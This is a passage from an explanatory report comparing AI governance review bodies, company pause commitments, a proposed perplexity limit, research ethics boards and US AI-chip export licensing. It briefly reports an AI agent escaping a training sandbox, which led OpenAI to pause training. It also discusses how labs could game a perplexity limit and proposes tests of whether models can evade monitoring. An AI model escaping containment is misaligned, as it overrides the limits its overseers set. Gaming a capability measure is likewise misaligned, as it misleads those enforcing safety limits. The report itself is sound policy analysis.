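Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and, under the design Anthropic published in 2023, can elect a majority of its directors. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent. The Trust could replace a board that neglected safety, but this would probably take too long to stop a particular release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the one situation in which the Trust has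 a direct say is when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the Trust must then approve.

Google DeepMind relies on councils led by its own executives. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level cannot be generally released until a governance body accepts the written case that it is safe. This default is stricter than OpenAI's, because the release does not go ahead if the reviewers do nothing. However, nobody outside Google chooses the reviewers.

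| Body | Who picks the members | What it sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Leadership's decisions, and reports it requests | Yes, if it objects |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Assessments of risk and safeguards | Shares the decision with the chief executive |
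| Anthropic's board and Trust | The Trust can elect most directors and picks its own successors | Risk reports | The board can overrule executives; the Trust must approve only when marginal risk is part of the case |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | The written safety case | Yes, above a capability threshold |

### A test in India that skipped the board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft mixed answers from an early version of GPT-4 into Bing search for some users in India without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that it had, and said the board had approved the tests afterwards.

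OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident, according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had raised it. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she learned that the joint board had approved only one. By Hagey's account, Altman also told a senior colleague in 2023 that the company's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. The company's top lawyer told the colleague that he had not said that.

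No known harm came from the India test, and a small trial may have been a sensible way to learn about the model. But the joint board could refuse only what someone brought to it, and had no independent way to find out what the two companies were running. A company could fix this by building its deployment software so that a model can't reach customers until the reviewers enter their own approval.

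### Axon's advisers resign

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only advise, but Axon listened at first. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed.

In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project as they were preparing to leave.

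The threat of a public resignation succeeded after the vote had failed. But the members could use it only once, and Axon lost the advisers most willing to object. The company's earlier restraint on face recognition also proved temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with the technology.

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's committee has stronger legal backing than Axon's advisers had. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. In return, they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed the original plan. The group says the most important one is that the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when making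 safety and security decisions.

The agreements also keep the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation and confirm that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the agreements were signed. The Foundation's other directors all sat on the company's board too at that point, so there was little other separation between the two boards.

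The mission-only duty rules out an openly commercial reason for releasing an unsafe model. It would be much harder to enforce against directors who sincerely believed that OpenAI had to stay ahead of less careful companies to fulfil its mission. A state lawyer would then have to challenge the directors' judgement of the AI race, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess such judgements.

### Delays and refusals on the record

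The clearest refusals by internal panels concern narrower systems. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, because its reviewers feared racial and gender bias. Microsoft's panel had restricted voice-mimicking software, and IBM's had rejected a client's request for advanced face recognition. These panels consisted of executives and other company leaders, so insiders sometimes refuse paying customers. Each refusal probably cost the company far less than delaying its main product would have.

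For frontier models, the known delays came from management:

- Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to put Mythos on general sale.
- In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
- OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the model's Critical cyber rating.
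- In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports.

None of these companies has said that a board forced its decision. A board could still have influenced the decisions privately, or executives may have acted because they expected it to object. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could publish the number of times the committee asked for changes without revealing anything sensitive about a model.

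A committee also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee now gets better or worse information.

The meetings probably cost little, but the safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A chief executive may find a continuing expense like this harder to accept than a delay of a few weeks.

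### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk.

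Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures by itself. Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Kaplan told *Time* that one company stopping by itself would not help anyone.

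Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. In the same *Time* article, Painter worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

If companies judge each new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models, the total risk can keep growing. Suppose existing models create a 5% chance of disaster, and a company's new model would raise it to 5.5%. The company might reasonably call the extra half a percentage point tolerable. If later developers reason the same way, the risk doubles to 10% after ten such releases, though none added more than half a point. Anthropic's reports are supposed to cover overall risk as well, so the company could at least announce that the total had become too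 high. GovAI points out that it might do so and proceed anyway.

OpenAI has had a similar escape clause since April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly announces the change and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

Defenders of the February change can fairly reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed a requirement in the security standard that would apply to the model, excluding certain attacks by insiders. A promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it just before it applies. Still, if the promise is public, people can see the change, which is embarrassing for the company. That advantage mostly disappears if the company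 never makes a promise.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and he still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). These decisions are decent evidence that a company under competitive pressure can accept some delay, but six weeks is short, and management could end the delay at any time.

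### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

If the main obstacle to a pause is that competitors carry on, an obvious remedy is for all companies to stop at the same point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

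The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of documents. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ words

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

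$L$ is called the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that no laboratory's models may go below. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's abilities draw on this one prediction process, so tracking it is key to understanding progress. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity floor would also catch improvements from better algorithms.

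Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcoming shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss would be easy to game and misses what models learn afterwards, in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index:

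| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It might also have pushed companies to put even more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same gap over a longer period, since OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

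Deliberate cheating would be simple too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, although it could be extremely capable. A developer could cheat less obviously by training a model to avoid one word that makes up a thousandth of the test text, cutting the word's usual probability from a half to one in $10^{30}$. This would raise the loss by about 0.07 and the perplexity by about 7%, while leaving the model almost as useful. Auditors with access to the training data and code could catch this, but it would be harder to judge a company that had changed its training method for reasons that might be legitimate.

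Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because laboratories could start with a flawed standard and improve it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and then progress very quickly if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much such a limit might slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure this result applies to the leading companies, but if it does, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

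Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. That covers more of the danger, but it also gives laboratories more results to dispute. A perplexity floor seems worth including in such a scheme, but a poor choice on its own.

### Independence and inside knowledge

Sceptics argue that a board chosen by a company racing its competitors can't bind it. The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors used their full legal power over the company to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The directors had explained their decision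 badly, so a better-prepared board might have prevailed. But vetoing a major release would anger many of the same employees, who often own shares in the company.

One argument for internal boards is that insiders see more and can act sooner. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both happened during training, and a government reviewer who sees a model only shortly before release may never learn that an earlier version escaped its sandbox. However, the same insiders had failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in in July, before the August pause.

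Both arguments can be right, because inside knowledge helps to find a problem, while independence matters when fixing it is expensive. Management will often accept a few weeks' delay or a new classifier without being forced. A board's power would matter most if a model were worth billions, the evidence of danger were ambiguous and a competitor were about to launch. There is no public example of an internal board prevailing over management in that situation.

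Internal boards also do little to spread control over AI. They bring a few more people into the decision, but not the people who would bear the harm. The OpenAI agreements are a partial exception, because elected state officials can enforce them.

Reviewers may be able to gain inside knowledge of a company without being appointed by it. Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside AI companies. In November, OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules they work under on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors could tell the public or a regulator things that a launch-time test would miss. Under the Preparedness Framework, though, OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision, and the assessors cannot veto it.

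## Ethics boards that review research before it starts

Safety boards inside AI companies disclose very little about what their reviews cost or how often reviewers disagree. Much better evidence exists on institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve or refuse research on people. Congress first required them in 1974, for institutions seeking health department grants, after the press revealed that government researchers had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama. The United States has about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

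### What the boards decide

Researchers generally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before recruiting anyone. The board checks that the researchers have kept the risks to participants low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that participants will know what they are agreeing to. It can approve the study, ask for changes or refuse. Low-risk studies can get an expedited review by one or a few members instead of a full board meeting, and some kinds of research are exempt.

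Most AI research never goes through this process. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards such as Stanford University's do not count a study of an algorithm as research on human subjects. Federal rules also tell boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team tested a face recognition program on volunteers, an IRB would ask how the team stored the volunteers' photographs, but not whether a police force might later use the program to identify protesters.

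### One protocol at 43 clinics

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) measured the burden of review while trying to run a single observational study at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, they report very different responses to the same protocol:

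| Response | Clinics |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full board review | 31 |
| Refused as too risky | 1 |

Research staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on these approvals, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. That averages about 109 hours per clinic. The wait for approval ranged from 52 to 798 days across the clinics, with a median of 286.

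Most of this effort did not change the research. About three quarters of the clinics sent the application back at least once, usually over the wording of the consent form, but only 12% required any change of substance or procedure. Twenty-three clinics wanted the consent form to include sections that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

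Some of these decisions must have been wrong, since the same protocol can't be both exempt and too risky to permit. Local conditions could justify a little variation, but probably not this much among clinics in one health system.

Researchers can take longer to submit an application than the board takes to approve it. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a quality-improvement study through 14 institutional review boards. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit the application, and the boards then took 14 days to approve it. The boards' requirements differed, as 11 sites had to document participants' consent and three did not.

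Institutions also pay to run the boards. Sugarman, Getz and colleagues (2005) estimated a median cost of about $740,000 a year at US academic medical centres. Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed the evidence in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and singled out multi-centre studies, where review by several local boards was likely to be a burden. They also found that nobody systematically gathered such evidence nationwide.

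### One board for every site

One remedy is to let a single board decide for all the sites in a study. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board for large cancer trials in 2001, and Wagner, Murray and colleagues (2010) compared institutions that used it with those that used their own. Reviews with the central board were about 34 days faster and took research staff about six fewer hours, saving $717 per initial review.

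But the central board cost $161,000 a month, so after these savings it still had a net cost of about $55,000 a month. At a saving of $717 per initial review, it would have needed about 225 initial reviews a month to pay for itself. Wagner and colleagues thought the savings would grow if institutions used the central board as intended. They did not compare the reviews' quality, because there was no standard definition of quality.

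Since January 2020, federal rules have generally required a single board to review federally funded studies that take place at more than one US institution. Researchers expect this to bring more work to independent IRBs, which do not belong to the organisations that run or sponsor the research. These boards' share of reviews of experimental drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, partly driven by private equity, reduced their number. Some policymakers worry that boards with a profit motive will favour reviewing more studies over reviewing them carefully, and the EU's privately run certifiers have a similar incentive.

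Using one board also makes each mistake more serious. In the veterans' study, the one board that refused kept only one clinic out. If that board had decided for all 43, it would have stopped the whole study. A careless approval would put participants at every site at risk.

### Whether IRBs protect participants

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards. The studies reported a good deal about how boards work and how much their decisions vary, but did not establish how well boards protect participants. Abbott and Grady called for research on this, and GAO found in 2023 that there was still no validated measure of that protection. One difficulty is separating the board's contribution from those of the researchers, their institution and the study's sponsor.

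Records of board meetings provide indirect evidence. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Members may have made that comparison on their own before the meeting. Still, the boards seem to have put a lot of their effort into the consent form, which was the easiest part of the application to edit.

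GAO investigators also tested three independent IRBs by submitting a study of a fictitious medical device, and GAO reported in 2009 that one board had approved it. That board stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. With only three boards in the test, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Even a documented mistake can be hard to judge. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 US sites compared two ranges of oxygen levels for premature babies, both within medical guidelines. Federal officials later concluded that the lead site's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in the lower range. The trial found that more babies died in that group, and paediatricians changed their guidelines as a result. The board should have required forms that disclosed the risks, but if it had refused the trial, doctors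 might have kept using the more dangerous range for years.

Federal inspections mostly show whether boards follow the rules. When the FDA sent boards formal warnings or restrictions, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards the agency chose to inspect, according to GAO. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years. Officials met in 2023 and 2024 to discuss how to measure boards' effectiveness but did not adopt a new method.

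### Stanford holds back grant money

Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to examine risks that IRBs are told to ignore. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) releases certain grants only after the researchers complete the review.

Applicants write a statement of at least a page about the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design will reduce those risks. HAI first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each selected proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond. Those teams exchange written answers with the panel, or meet its chairs, until the panel is satisfied.

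The ESR can delay funding and recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision. Researchers can still take the same project to another funder.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

Some of the resulting commitments affected the research design. The panel asked one team whether the AI tutors it was building would replace teachers. It also worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present, to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity.

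Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, had promised to take privacy seriously but had not said how. After further discussion, it agreed to explain in every paper how the system protects privacy and why those protections matter. This safeguard is fairly weak because an employer who copies the technology can leave the protections out.

In a later case, researchers planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed monitoring its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

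### The reviewers' workload

Bernstein and colleagues do not report how many hours the panel worked, but a rough estimate is possible. With two readers each, the 35 small proposals required 70 readings, or about five for each of 15 panellists. If each reading took two hours, the total would be 140 hours, not counting meetings and follow-up. At the same rate, 400 proposals would take 1,600 hours.

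In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the review's founders, called scaling up the biggest challenge. Bernstein and colleagues suggest staff or junior researchers could screen proposals first, which might halve the number professors need to read.

The burden on applicants seems modest. One engineer described the statement as a reason to "sit down and spend two hours" thinking of bad uses for the technology. No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they wouldn't have time for a heavier process. One researcher who went through several rounds said the last one felt like busywork.

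By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The submission gives examples of changes to projects, but no data on how many projects changed or whether researchers kept their commitments.

### What researchers say and what they do

In the first-year survey of researchers with small grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Researchers on 12 of the 35 projects did not reply, and if the review influenced none of those projects, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. But the survey may have missed some influence because it left out the six large projects, all of which had to respond to the panel.

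In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, and one of them had reorganised the project around privacy. Six were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

These answers are decent evidence that researchers found the process tolerable, especially as everyone surveyed was willing to go through it again. They also show the kinds of change a panel can prompt, but not what the researchers would have done without it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few people applied for the grants because of the ethics review. Researchers may also have been reluctant to criticise a process tied to their funding.

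*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag ethical concerns. It compared 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn with their later public versions. Authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 papers, had mainly changed the wording in 153, and had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for instance by removing details that identified people.

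Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Conference reviewers also see the work when most of it is finished, so the ESR, which reviews projects before they start, should have a better chance of changing them. However, the conference study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

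The ESR faces a similar problem after HAI releases the money, because it has much less influence over the researchers. It planned to ask for updates in annual grant reports. A stronger check would be to compare the commitments in its roughly 160 reviews with the papers and software the projects produced.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Even that check could not show which changes the researchers would have made anyway, so HAI would need a comparison group. It could ask every applicant for a statement, choose which projects to fund, and then randomly pick some for the panel to review before the money arrives. The others could get the panel's comments a year later, unless a proposal looks too dangerous to leave unreviewed that long. This would measure the effect of the panel but not of writing the statement, which may account for much of the benefit.

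People who did not know which projects the panel had seen would then compare the original plans with later protocols, data releases and papers. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a real change. Researchers in the two groups might share the panel's advice with each other, which would make its effect look smaller.

Finding enough projects could be the main obstacle to a trial. If 17% of projects would change substantively without the panel, a guess borrowed from the conference study, a trial would need about 120 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 540 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 27%. At the ESR's average of roughly 32 proposals a year, the smaller trial would take about four years and the larger one about 17 years. Several universities could finish sooner by running the trial together, and they could also record the staff hours,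 delays and abandoned projects in each group.

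## Export licences for AI chips and data centres

Most of the review bodies described so far examine an AI system or a research project. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can intervene earlier, because companies need a licence from it to export the most powerful AI chips to many countries, and nobody can build a large AI data centre without such chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. Data centres inside the United States don't need an export licence.

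### How an application moves

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 5,000 Nvidia chips. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from a Washington think tank, sets out the official timetable, which starts when the exporter applies:

1. BIS has nine days for a first review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies.
2. The Defense, Energy and State departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. An agency that misses this deadline counts as having no objection.
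3. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and makes the decision after hearing the others.
4. An agency that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where the agencies vote, and then to cabinet secretaries and the president.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must settle the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time the exporter spends answering questions. If BIS misses that deadline, the exporter must keep waiting and cannot make the sale. The Defense Department, however, loses its say in the decision if it takes too long to respond.

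The outcome also depends on the review policy for the destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default and the exporter must justify an exception, whereas case-by-case review has no default outcome.

In 2024 the US Commerce Department extended an older scheme for "validated end users" so that data centres could be approved in advance. The operator describes its security and customers and accepts inspections. If the department approves, exporters can ship chips to the operator without a licence for each order. This saves time for a company that buys chips every few months, but officials see fewer individual sales.

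Similarly, a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lists buyers that can receive advanced chips without a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects the rule to save about 50 applications a year, which it values at $950. The estimate is based on about half an hour to fill in each application and excludes the time spent waiting for an answer.

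### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the first broad controls on AI chips for China, which date from October 7, 2022. The original limits combined a chip's speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. The 2023 update relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

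$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An Nvidia H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying those two figures gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new limits but had fast memory that made it useful for running models. Each time, Nvidia could work out from the scope trigger how good a chip it could sell without applying for a licence.

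In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States' closest allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy practically none, and most countries were in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H200s, not counting chips imported by approved data centre operators or in small orders.

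The rule also split the scheme for pre-approved data centres in two. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could get one approval covering sites in many countries, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country.

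Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how they would have worked.

The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although BIS enforced it for only some destinations. Companies were confused enough that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 confirming that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences (Mondaq, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

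### H20 and H200 sales to China

The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, but in July it assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*, a repost of a news report from that August, says that BIS had still not issued any.

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US customers' orders, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export.

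Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a middle-tier country.

The government also has a financial interest in these sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States imposed higher tariffs alongside the rule on chips with the same performance as those it covers. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect the tariff then.

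The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted that exporters would submit about 100 more licence applications a year because they no longer faced a presumption of denial. This is a rare official estimate of how many applications a strict rule deters. Yet months after the White House cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, which attributes this to delays at BIS. China's government had also discouraged companies from buying the chips, so faster licensing might not have produced many sales.

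### The rules in December 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The same position complicated the government's use of export powers against Fable 5.

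The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows this gap by regulating the chips in the data centre. It also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The main licence requirements are now:

| Destination or user | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| China, H200 class or below | Needed, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
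| China, more powerful chips | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Needed, with case-by-case review |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| UAE | Needed, except for approved buyers |

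Other arms-embargoed countries and some others that the United States considers a security risk also need licences. Most close allies do not.

A "large amount" of computing means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, a small number for training a frontier model. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more computing than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

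*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS did not write the rule itself but will have to process the extra applications.

Congress may soon add more. Lawmakers moved in July to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The negotiated text of December 8 includes all three, and Congress was expected to pass new controls within days, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026):

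- The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to review licences for advanced chips to China and other adversaries.
- The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The Match Act aims to get allies such as the Netherlands to match US controls on chipmaking equipment.

The first of these resembles a ratification requirement but is weaker. If Congress did nothing for 30 days, the licence would take effect. To block a sale, both chambers would have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto. Since the president's own officials would have approved the licence, opponents would usually need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

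### The licence backlog

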